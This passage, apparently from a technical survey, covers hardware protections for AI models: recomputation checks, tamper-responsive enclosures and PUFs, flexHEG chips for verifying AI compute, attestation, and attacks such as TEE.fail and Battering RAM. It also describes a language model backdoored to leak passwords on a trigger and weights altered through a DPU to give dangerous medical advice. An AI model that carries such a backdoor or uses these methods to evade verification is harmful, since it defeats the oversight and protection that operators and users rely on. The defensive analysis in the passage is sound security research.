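They also lowered the controller's voltage further during less critical movements. Together, the methods cut the energy used for computation by an average of 40.6% without reducing task success. This saving would extend battery life by about 15% to 30%. These results come from simulations with random errors and assume that the memory is intact.

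An attacker could do more damage than random errors. A flipped bit in an 8-bit weight changes it by a limited amount, so the results may stay within the normal range. The circuit replaces out-of-range results with zero, so an attacker who can push a chosen result out of range might delete the signal that indicates a pedestrian. The circuit should therefore report what it replaces. The system also uses the camera image to judge how critical a movement is, so a false image might cause it to lower the voltage at a dangerous moment. The tests did not cover any of these attacks.

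Range limits also miss many accidental faults. Zheng and colleagues tested an earlier method that applies these limits during training. It found half of the defective GPUs in real incidents and a third of the errors the researchers injected, on average 25 training steps late. One defective GPU's errors were smaller than 0.001.

### Calculating twice

Repeating a calculation and comparing the results can reveal errors of any size. The processor has to add the numbers in the same order each time, because the order affects rounding. Zheng and colleagues found that enforcing a fixed order changed training speed by less than 0.01%.

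Repeating every calculation would double the work, so operators look for checks that need less computation. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. Lei and colleagues compared fingerprints of the two versions and found 12 of their 18 incidents this way. In one case, a single bit had flipped in a GPU's memory and ECC had not reported it.

Google's Ironwood chip repeats randomly chosen operations on different circuits that would otherwise be idle. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), this found defective chips that every other test had missed, without slowing the work. Google also repeats whole training steps that look suspicious. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google repeated about 0.25% of steps and that 6% of these repeats confirmed a hardware fault, which is about one in every 6,700 training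 steps.

A device with a permanent defect may produce the same wrong answer twice, so it is safer to repeat the calculation on another device. Meta compares the results of every pair of GPUs in each of its AMD GPU servers and removes a server if one GPU's results differ from those of all the others. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta's checks found more than twice as many faults as the manufacturer's tool.

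Zheng and colleagues instead give two halves of a cluster the same data and compare their results, using a third copy to settle disagreements. Their system found all the confirmed defective GPUs and 91% of injected errors. The 91% figure is more informative, because the confirmed GPUs exclude any defective ones that nobody has found.

Comparing copies can't reveal a fault that they all share, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Such a fault is unlikely to occur by accident, but an attacker could cause one by corrupting the file from which all the copies load their weights. A voltage glitch on a shared power line might also disturb two processors in the same way. If a robot has two computers, they should therefore have separate power supplies and run slightly out of step.

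Random sampling is also less effective against attackers than against defects. If a system checks a random 10% of its calculations, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30 independent faults, since 1 − 0.9^30 is about 0.96. A defective chip will eventually produce that many faults, but an attacker who needs only one wrong result has a 90% chance of escaping detection.

Robots have less time than training clusters to detect and correct errors. Xie and colleagues point out that repeating a calculation after an error may take too long for a machine that has to react immediately. A robot could slow down while it checks, if it is somewhere safe to do so.

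### A chip with built-in fault detection

Maji and colleagues built a chip that protects its weights and senses disturbances. It runs a small neural network that recognises a person's thumbprint, as a smart card might. The chip uses the encryption circuit it already needs for reading its weights as the sensor, because such circuits are very sensitive to faults. While the network calculates, the encryption circuit runs beside it and checks its own parity. A pulse strong enough to disturb the network will probably disturb the encryption circuit too and raise an alarm. The chip can then repeat the calculation, and it warns the user if the errors continue.

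With the protection turned off, the researchers searched for the spot where electromagnetic pulses did the most harm. They then turned the protection back on and made 100,000 attempts each against the weights, the input and the calculations. The chip detected every fault. With no misses in 100,000 independent attempts, the true miss rate for such pulses is probably below 3 in 100,000.

The protection increased the chip's area by only 5.9%, compared with 104% for an older encryption chip that duplicated its circuits. But it also increased the energy for each multiplication and addition by 37%, which matters for a device that runs on a battery.

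These results apply to broad disturbances. The pulses came from a probe 4 millimetres wide, so it would be hard to hit the network without also hitting the encryption circuit. A laser might corrupt one calculation and leave the sensor undisturbed. The researchers assumed that the attacker had studied the system thoroughly, but reported no attacks aimed at the detector itself.

### Attacks on the checker

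Every check ends in a decision, such as whether two numbers match. An attacker who can make a processor skip one instruction, as Gaine and colleagues did, could skip that decision instead of corrupting the model. A second fault could suppress a warning that is only one bit long. Designers can make these attacks harder by repeating the comparison at unpredictable moments and by using a long code to mean "no error", so that a single flipped bit cannot produce it. They can also make the robot stop if it receives no confirmation that the check has run.

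A checker can also fail without an attack. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* describes an error-repair program that failed without warning. The researchers had unknowingly been timing how long it took to fail, and the figures looked plausible. They now require a successful test repair before each measurement. An operator can similarly test a checker by regularly injecting a known, harmless error and confirming that the alarm goes off.

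Even a perfect check of the data and calculations cannot show whether the original input was true. Maji and colleagues' chip verifies that a thumbprint has not changed on its way from the card reader, but interference at the fingerprint sensor would alter the data before the reader encrypted it. Similarly, if a false signal removes a pedestrian from a robot's camera image before the camera digitizes it, the weights will match their tags, the sums will agree, the values will look normal and a second computer will give the same answer. Only a check on the sensor itself, such as the black pixels or a comparison with lidar, could reveal the attack.

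## Enclosures and chips that resist tampering

Someone who opens a device and reads its secret key can change the weights and calculate new tags to match. Makers therefore try to keep intruders away from the key, or to destroy it before an intruder can read it.

### What an attacker gains by opening a device

Keys are the best target because they are small and unlock everything else. A company might encrypt 100 GB of weights with a single 32-byte key, so a thief with the key and a copy of the storage has the whole model. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) lists several known attacks on hardware. Researchers extracted disk-encryption keys from computers by listening to the wires between a security chip and the rest of the machine. Others showed how to alter payment terminals to copy card data and PINs. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggest that the US National Security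 Agency could intercept equipment in transit and add backdoors that the buyer could hardly detect.

An open case also gives an attacker room to attach a probe to a data line or place a coil near a chip. Some large chips consist of several pieces of silicon in one package, and AMD (2025) warns that someone who takes the package apart can read the chip's unencrypted configuration from the connections between the pieces.

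Stealing a key from a chip costs much more the first time than it does on later chips of the same design. bunniestudios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, a hardware engineer's blog post, estimates that a laboratory with a few million dollars' worth of equipment has a good chance of recovering a key from almost any permanent storage. The hard part is finding where the key is on the chip. After that, repeating the attack on another chip of the same design takes days and costs tens of thousands of dollars. That cost would deter a thief who wants one robot's delivery records, but not one who wants an AI model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

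### Seals, resin, meshes and sensors

Seals are the cheapest protection, but an inspector must be able to tell a genuine seal from a replacement. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. They still consider seals and cameras useful in data centres, because replacing thousands of seals unnoticed is much harder than replacing one.

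Potting means filling the space around a circuit with hard resin. An intruder has to remove the resin without breaking the parts underneath, which takes time and skill. But resin doesn't react to the attack, so it only delays someone who has stolen the device and can work on it for months.

A tamper switch detects when somebody lifts a device's cover. Amazon's key-management module has a hard metal case with a tamper switch that erases its keys. A switch under the cover may not detect a hole drilled elsewhere, so better-protected devices surround the circuit with a mesh of thin conductive tracks that zigzag across the whole enclosure. A monitoring circuit measures the tracks' resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts a track or joins two of them.

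A barrier around a whole circuit board can protect ordinary processors and memory chips that could not withstand a physical attack on their own, but their security then depends entirely on the barrier. Staat and colleagues cite researchers who used needles to get past the protection of two payment terminals. Meshes are also expensive to make, and nobody can open one for a repair and seal it again.

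Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. A light sensor reacts when somebody opens the package or aims a laser at the chip. A voltage sensor detects glitches, and a temperature sensor can detect an attempt to cool the memory so that its contents last longer without power. Each sensor needs a permitted range wide enough that ordinary conditions, such as cold mornings for a robot that works outdoors in winter, don't register as an attack.

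### Listening to the inside of a server

A server case is large and irregular, which makes a mesh impractical. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. The waves bounce off every surface, so the case has a characteristic response, and a foreign object changes it. A monitor compares each new response with a stored reference and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

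The researchers tested the system by having a machine lower metal needles through holes they had drilled beforehand. In an empty box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. A running server was harder to monitor because its fans moved and its temperature changed with the workload. The researchers therefore discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most in normal use. They then tested the system for ten days with a needle 1 mm thick, inserted 40 mm deep.

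With the threshold set so that normal operation caused no alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Cheap radio chips detected it at 90 to 108 of them. But all 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The needle also fitted through about 50 other holes, and protecting those areas would take more antennas.

The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than the detection rate, because the researchers chose the threshold to fit the ten days of data. The processor's temperature varied by more than 20 °C during the test, but a server may be exposed to larger temperature swings, as well as vibration and humidity, during shipping, and its parts will age.

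### A key made from the enclosure

Meshes and radio monitors need constant power, even in a warehouse. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids this by deriving the key from the enclosure itself. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between objects of the same design, and a circuit can turn measurements of those differences into a number that nobody can reproduce by building another copy.

*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) studies a foil wrapped around a circuit board. Two layers of electrodes in the foil form hundreds of small capacitors, called cells. When the device starts, a circuit enclosed by the foil measures the cells and uses the measurements to calculate the key that decrypts the stored data. Drilling through the foil while the device is off changes enough cells that the circuit calculates the wrong key and cannot decrypt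 the data.

The cells also change slightly with temperature, humidity and age. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that the circuit must tolerate these changes but still react to a drill. One common method divides the possible measurements into intervals. Suppose each interval is 10 units wide, and a cell measures 48 when the maker seals the device. The centre of the interval from 40 to 50 is 45, so the circuit stores a correction of −3.

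A year later the cell measures 51, which belongs to the next interval. The correction brings it to 48, so the circuit still gets the right bits. If a drill changes the measurement to 70, the corrected value is 67 and the bits are wrong. The correction does not have to be secret, because it shows where in its interval the original value lay but not which interval it was.

An error-correcting code corrects the few cells that still come out wrong, so the device fails to recover its key less than once in a million starts. The code must not be so strong that it also corrects the errors caused by a thin drill.

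An intruder might measure the undamaged cells and try to guess the others. Maringer and Hiller calculated how many cells a foil needs to make guessing its key as hard as guessing 128 random bits. In a practical scenario with eight intervals per cell, it needs at least 459. Each cell supplies 3 bits, so the circuit starts with 1,377 bits, more than ten times the strength of the final key. The extra bits allow for noise and for what the intruder can learn. They also showed that 1,400 cells are enough if the intrusion destroys 18% of them in one attack model, or 36% in another. These figures are theoretical benchmarks for random noise, so a real foil should have a margin for other changes.

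A PUF protects a device best while the device is switched off. Once it is running, its circuits hold the key, and measuring the foil again might take seconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend adding sensors that react within milliseconds. These sensors need power too, but only while the device is on.

### From detection to erased keys

In a device with a mesh and a battery, a tamper response works as follows.

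1. A circuit repeatedly measures the mesh and the other sensors.
2. A monitor compares the measurements with the permitted ranges.
3. If one is out of range, the monitor erases the master key, which the device keeps only in memory that needs power.
4. The other keys are encrypted with the master key, so they become useless, and so does all the data they protect.
5. The device stops sending its regular "all OK" signal, which tells the operator to investigate before anybody uses it again.

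Erasing a key is much faster than erasing data. Overwriting a terabyte of storage at 5 GB a second takes more than three minutes, whereas a 32-byte key can be erased almost at once. But a processor running a model may also hold a decrypted copy of the weights in its working memory. An Nvidia H100 can move about 3,000 GB a second to and from its 80 GB of memory, so clearing all of it would take at least 27 milliseconds. The enclosure needs enough stored energy to finish clearing the memory after an intruder cuts the power.

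The battery also has to power the sensors whenever the device is unplugged. Staat and colleagues argue that the device must treat a loss of power as tampering, because somebody could have altered the monitor while it was off. A flat battery therefore erases the keys, just as drilling into the enclosure would, and the owner needs a safe way to load new ones.

False alarms become frequent in a large installation even if each device is reliable. If 10,000 devices each had one false alarm every ten years, the operator would face almost three a day. Heat, vibration, ageing or an attacker could cause them. Jamming the radio monitor designed by Staat and colleagues would set off the tamper response. They say jamming would therefore bring an attacker no advantage, which is true of a thief, but a saboteur may want to set off the response. The metal case gives some protection against jamming. Requiring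 two different sensors to agree before the response is triggered would add more, but an intruder would then have to evade only one of them, as with a robot's camera and lidar.

### The FIPS 140 levels

Buyers cannot easily judge an enclosure themselves, so many rely on FIPS 140, the American government's standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. The current version, FIPS 140-3, has four levels.

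| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | a strong enclosure that erases the keys when somebody opens it |
| 4 | an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Amazon's module has level 3 physical security. IBM's 4767, a plug-in card for servers, reached level 4, the highest, with a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature. IBM's first level 4 card, the 4758, dates to 1998, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Yet Petrie and Aarne counted only four level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, all from IBM or Private Machines.

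One reason is the cost of covering every side. Staat and colleagues write that making IBM's modules takes a series of intricate steps and intensive quality control. A complete envelope also traps heat and prevents repairs. Many customers keep their equipment in guarded rooms, where level 3 may be enough.

Nobody has publicly broken the four devices, but this is weaker evidence of security than it sounds, because makers of such hardware keep their designs secret and few outsiders have studied them. In cryptography, by contrast, researchers trust a method largely because many people have publicly tried and failed to break it. Petrie and Aarne think that state-backed attackers could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

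### The exposed back of a chip

Some chips have their own mesh, usually over the front, where the wiring is. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains why this leaves the back exposed. Most high-performance chips sit face down in their package, so the bare silicon at the back faces up. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so someone who removes the lid and thins the silicon can watch transistors switch, or inject faults with a laser, without disturbing the mesh.

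Two AMD security bulletins describe optical attacks on an older family of the company's FPGAs. These chips load an encrypted file that defines their circuits, and they must decrypt it before use. *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026) reports that academic researchers could recover the decrypted contents with light. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (September 2026) reports that another researcher read parts of such a file as they crossed a connection inside the chip. A similar attack might expose a model's decrypted weights, although neither bulletin covers this.

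AMD replied that the chips were not designed to withstand these attacks. In September it advised customers at higher risk to consider tamper-responsive enclosures or potting.

On 12 November 2026, AMD announced the Versal TR chips, which have built-in protection against physical attacks. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reprints the announcement. The chips combine ordinary processors, reprogrammable circuits and AI circuits that can perform up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second. AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, full of sensors that detect physical attacks, to the entire back of the main one. The chip will not start if somebody has tampered with this protective layer or removed it. The product page also mentions "cryptographic binding" between the two pieces. AMD has not explained the term, but TechRadar infers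 that it prevents an attacker from fitting a substitute.

The new chips also have a second glitch detector, which covers glitches on two power supplies at once. They fit the same circuit boards as the standard versions, so a maker can design a product now and switch later. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and start full production in the first half of 2028.

AMD cautions that the protection covers only specified methods of attack and that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". Outsiders cannot test the chips until samples are available. The French research institute CEA-Leti had already presented a shield for the back of a chip in 2017. TechRadar cites researchers who judged such defences in 2024 to be highly effective but expensive and made to order. If AMD can sell one as a standard part, smaller makers will be able to use it.

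In a robot, a Versal TR chip could protect the keys and the model from someone who steals the machine. It would not protect the camera cable or the motor wires, which are outside the chip. The announcement does not cover AMD's server processors, whose threat model still excludes physical attacks.

### Sealing AI accelerators against their owners

Data centres mostly rely on walls and guards to keep strangers away from their accelerators. Walls and guards don't help when others want to check what the owner is doing. For example, two states might agree not to train a model above a certain size, but neither would let the other's inspectors study its most valuable software.

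*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical solution called flexHEG. Each AI chip or group of chips would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small computer, the guarantee processor. This computer would monitor the data going in and out and sign statements about the work, such as "this model took less than a given amount of computing to train". The other state could check the signature without seeing the model. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking a training run that exceeds a limit.

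Without the enclosure, the owner could bypass the guarantee processor or steal its signing key. How strong the enclosure must be depends on what is being guaranteed. For statements about past work, tamper evidence may be enough, since an inspector who finds a broken enclosure can disregard the processor's records. For promises about future work, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before the owner could remove the controls, because a state that openly abandons an agreement does not care about broken seals.

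### Heat, cables and repairs

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to leave the enclosure. If the protective layer goes between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to conduct heat extremely well. A layer that adds a thermal resistance of only 0.01 °C per watt would make the chip 12 °C hotter. If the enclosure surrounds the cooling plate as well, air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and an intruder could try to use the same openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal-coated foam. The foam would block a straight path through the wall, and a radio monitor could check its shape. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to another loop outside.

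Accelerators also exchange huge amounts of data by cable, and the owner could read or alter anything that leaves the enclosure unencrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. The fast links of an H100 carry 900 GB a second, and the chip can perform about 1,980 trillion simple operations a second, so encrypting the links would take the equivalent of

900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

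of its computing capacity. Encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would take about 11%, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure. Newer hardware has made the cabling problem easier. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections between all 72 of its GPUs, according to VentureBeat.

Small enclosures need repairs less often than large ones, which matters because opening an enclosure for a repair would defeat its purpose. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight of them has a 34% chance of at least one failure, and an enclosure with 72 has a 98% chance. The maker could include spare accelerators and leave failed ones in place, but this works poorly in networks where each accelerator passes data to its neighbours. But large enclosures are quicker to introduce, because they can fit a standard rack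 and need fewer changes to each accelerator.

### What exists by late 2026

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027. They estimated that a version built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware at the frontier of AI development, from when a manufacturer starts work. If work started in April 2025, the older hardware would be displaced at the end of 2028 at the earliest, so Petrie and Aarne favoured parts that companies can add to existing machines.

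Researchers have built some parts of a tamper-resistant system. One flexHEG prototype measures an accelerator's power use to check what kind of work it is doing. The radio monitor worked on an ordinary server, though not on one full of modern accelerators. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes a talk on tests that physically destroyed a data-centre GPU in response to tampering, an approach that faces serious legal and safety obstacles. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement, jonathan h wrote that its product stops modifications as small as a nanometre, but gave no test results. None of these projects has produced a sealed accelerator that outsiders have tried to break.

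Companies and governments currently rely on simpler measures. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of GPUs, covers more than 100,000 of them. Nvidia will require many foreign cloud companies to install it and also plans physical inspections. The Chip Security Act, proposed in the US Congress, would require location tracking for exported AI chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed it in 2026 and a version was added to the Senate's defence bill. These measures may reveal that a chip has moved, but they don't stop its owner from opening it.

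### Should rules on AI depend on sealed hardware?

Supporters of hardware-based verification point out that chips are easier to control than software, because anybody can copy a model or an algorithm but only a few companies can make an accelerator. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would barely affect other computing. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, add that this verification could let countries export AI chips more widely while protecting both sides' secrets.

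Cost is one objection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that companies might accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with strong political support. These are rough guesses, and nobody knows what a finished enclosure would cost. A function that permanently disables accelerators would also add the cost of those ruined by false alarms. If 100,000 accelerators each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in a year, about 100 would be ruined annually.

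A more serious objection is that the security is untested, because the owner can study the hardware for years with a state's resources. O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against such attackers among the open problems. However, an enclosure that can be broken is still useful if breaking it is expensive enough. If opening each one cost $20,000, opening the enclosures of 100,000 accelerators would cost $2 billion and would be hard to hide. This argument works only if every device has its own key and breaking one doesn't unlock the others. It also depends on the cost per device, which Petrie and Aarne acknowledge is difficult to estimate. Independent teams could produce a first estimate by attacking a few dozen prototypes and publishing the time and money they spent.

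Many buyers will also fear that someone else could disable their chips. Kellerman asks in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* whether the rest of the world could accept chips that the United States can track and shut down remotely. Similar mechanisms could be used to spy on a chip's owner. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who originated the idea, says the design does not enable covert surveillance. Buyers could check this more easily if the design were published and they could scan randomly chosen chips to confirm that the factory had followed it.

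Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. But they suggest that the guarantee processor might itself block a chip if its owner did not regularly install an approved update, for example every three months. Whoever approves these updates could then withhold them to disable a country's accelerators.

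One proposal is for several states to share the power to approve updates. If three of five states had to approve each update, no two could impose or block one. Any three acting together could still do either, so a state would have reason to join only if it trusted at least some of the others not to combine against it.

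## Proving that a device runs the unaltered model

A sealed enclosure makes a device hard to alter, but someone far away cannot see which program the device is running. The operator of a delivery robot may want evidence of what is running before sending the robot the key to its encrypted weights, and a hospital may want the same before sending patient records to a rented GPU. Attestation provides this evidence as a signed statement from the hardware about what software it is running and in what state.

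### From a key in the chip to a signed statement

Attestation combines hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one bit gives a completely different fingerprint. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot make new ones.

When a robot starts up in the morning, the process might work as follows.

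1. Back in the factory, the chip's maker fixed a private key and a short start-up program in the chip, where later software cannot change them. The maker also signed a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The start-up program checks the signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call this secure boot.
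3. Each program also hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a running record, called the measurement.
4. The software that loads the model hashes the weights and adds that result too.
5. The operator's server sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs the measurement and the random number together.
6. The server checks the certificate and the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If everything matches, it sends the key to the weights.

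The chip updates the measurement M with the hash function H:

M_new = H(M_old, H(program))

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so malicious software that is already in the record can add to it but cannot restore the value M would have had without that software. The random number stops an attacker from resending an earlier statement.

Secure boot accepts anything the maker has signed, including an old version with a known flaw. The measurement shows which version started, so the server can withhold the key from a robot running outdated software.

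All of this depends on the key and program fixed in the chip, which engineers call the root of trust. PUFsecurity (2026), a company that sells security circuits, describes Caliptra, an open-source root of trust designed to give every chip in a cloud server a verifiable identity and a trusted way to start.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed this measurement after the server chose the random number. If the key has never left the chip, a genuine chip made the signature. If the chip also works as designed, the measurement describes the software and weights it loaded.

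An unaltered model can still behave harmfully. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises advice from Microsoft and Nvidia to check the signature on a downloaded model before testing its behaviour. The signature helps establish which file a company has received, which testing cannot do, but it does not show how the model will behave. The same article describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor, a harmful response to a secret trigger, in a public language model. When the trigger appeared while the model was being used as a coding assistant, the model disclosed the project's passwords and keys. If the publisher of such a model had signed it, the file would pass every step above.

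The measurement is also taken only when the model is loaded, so if a bit flips later, the chip will keep signing the old value. The signature does not show where the chip is or whether its owner has attached a probe to the board.

### Memory that the operator cannot read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor meant to keep data and code safe even from the machine's operator. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates three roles that normally overlap. A cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one.

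Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing extends this protection to models. The GPU produces its own attestation but relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor to prepare and send it work. A customer therefore has to trust both chips and the connection between them.

The processor encrypts the data it writes to a TEE's memory, because the memory chips are separate parts that an intruder can reach. Full protection also requires detecting when someone changes the data (integrity) or replaces it with an old, once-valid copy (freshness).

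Early versions of SGX for personal computers guaranteed the integrity and freshness of a small amount of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that the move to servers raised the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB, and that the makers gave up these guarantees to achieve this. Storing an eight-byte integrity tag for each 64-byte block would take about 125 GB per terabyte of data, and the processor would have to fetch and check a tag at every read.

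### Why TEE.fail worked

The server versions also use deterministic encryption. The ciphertext, or encrypted data, depends on only three things:

C = E(K, A, P)

C is the ciphertext, K the processor's secret key, A the address in memory and P the original data. K stays the same while the machine is running, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. A randomised method would mix in a number that changes with every write, but the processor would have to store all those numbers.

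Suppose one address holds a patient's test result, which is either "positive" or "negative". Someone watching the connection between processor and memory sees only two different ciphertexts for that address. Once they learn which one means "positive", they can read every later result without knowing K or breaking the encryption.

Keys can leak in the same way. A signing program works through its private key a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it fetches one of a small set of prepared numbers from memory. An observer who recognises the ciphertext of each prepared number can tell which one the program fetched, and so learns that part of the key. Programmers write such code so that its timing reveals nothing, but this does not hide repeated ciphertexts.

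In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract the key used for Intel's attestation from a server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They observed a single signing operation through a probe between the processor and a memory module. The probe cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such equipment. The attacker must also control the operating system, but a TEE is supposed to protect against that too.

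With the stolen key, the researchers could sign any measurement they liked on any computer. They also presented an Nvidia GPU attestation from a different machine as their own. A language-model service then passed all its checks while running without any protection. Customers would see a valid proof of privacy while the operator read every question. The operator could also swap the model for a cheaper or altered one, because the forged attestation could contain the original model's hash.

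### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two other sets of attacks, both on older DDR4 memory, had appeared a few weeks earlier. WireTap, from the same universities as TEE.fail, also relied on spotting repeated ciphertexts. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interfered with the connection to the memory.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of probe | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
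| WireTap | DDR4 | about $1,000 | listens | extracts an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under $50 | redirects data | reads and changes SGX memory, falsifies SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | listens | extracts SGX and TDX attestation keys, and signing keys from SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then save encrypted data and put it back later or somewhere else, and the processor will decrypt it because nothing checks whether it is current. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* describes how researchers used this against an AMD server. They recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and put it back while a malicious one was starting. The chip then produced a genuine signature attesting that the malicious machine was legitimate. Replacing the keys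 would not have helped, because none had been stolen.

In 2024, the same team had shown a simpler version, BadRAM, which needed about $10 and brief access to a memory module. Intel and AMD responded by adding a check for duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM evades that check by behaving normally until the machine has started.

Each Intel processor has its own attestation key, so a theft exposes only one processor's identity. But a server that accepts any genuine processor can't detect that a key has been stolen, so an attacker needs the key of only one of them. Keysight calls this "break once, run everywhere". This weakens the argument that sealed AI chips are safe as long as breaking one doesn't unlock the others, because a single stolen key may be enough to forge statements about machines that don't exist.

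### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both responded that they had never promised protection against an attacker who attaches a probe to the circuit board. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack works on several generations of server processors but does not change the company's position on physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fixes, for the same reason.

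Schneier objects that physical access is the very threat secure enclaves should protect against. A cloud operator owns the building and the server, and customers buy a TEE so they don't have to trust the operator. One of Schneier's readers, Rob Stubbs, replied that the main benefit of a TEE is protecting data from malicious software on the same machine, and that resisting physical attacks would require the kind of tamper protection that key-storage modules have.

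Each side is right about some customers. A company that rents GPUs from a large cloud provider mostly faces threats from hackers and other tenants, and a TEE still helps against them. Chuang and colleagues concentrated on blockchain services, some of which let anyone join with a home computer that passes attestation. In that case the computer's owner is the obvious potential attacker, so excluding physical attacks removes most of the protection. Two states checking each other's AI training would have the same problem and could not rely on a TEE without a strong enclosure around it.

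Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes the researchers as suggesting a stopgap, which is to place a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data so that the ciphertext no longer repeats. This doubles the memory the data needs, which is practical for a few keys, but 100 GB of weights would take up 200 GB.

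Integrity tags would not be enough either. They make it harder to change or replay data, as Battering RAM does, but they don't stop an attacker who only eavesdrops. De Meulemeester's slides for *BadRAM* list two more thorough remedies. The first is stronger encryption, which Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. The second is putting the memory inside the processor's package, which limits how much memory a machine can have. Some AI accelerators are already built this way.

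Since the disclosure, some services have begun to check that a processor is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. An attacker then needs a key from one of perhaps a hundred guarded machines rather than from any machine in the world. Both measures are sensible, but they require users to trust the data centre's operator again, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary.

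### Changing the weights after the check

An attacker may be able to alter a model's weights without touching the server. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a way to do this over the network on an Nvidia computing platform. The attack goes through either of two helper chips that many servers contain. A data-processing unit (DPU) handles networking, encryption and some security tasks. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators manage the server remotely, even when it is switched off.

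An attacker who controls the DPU can read and change the server's memory directly while the model is running. Scripps News, which carried CNN's report, describes two altered models. One gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the other told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The change took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it. A measurement taken when the model loaded would still have matched the unaltered model.

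Smaller changes could be harder to notice. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's warning that an altered model might write code with a particular security flaw. A programmer who found the flaw would probably take it for an ordinary mistake by the model.

The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach the DPU or BMC, and the server's owner must have left certain protections off. The first condition is easier to meet than it should be. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that the company runZero found more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs in 2026 and counted 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. Not all of them have these flaws, and the count includes BMCs in ordinary servers as well as in those that run AI. But according to CNN, the flaws would give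 attackers a way into the systems that Eclypsium attacked. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes a similar search by the company's security team, which found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working attacks.

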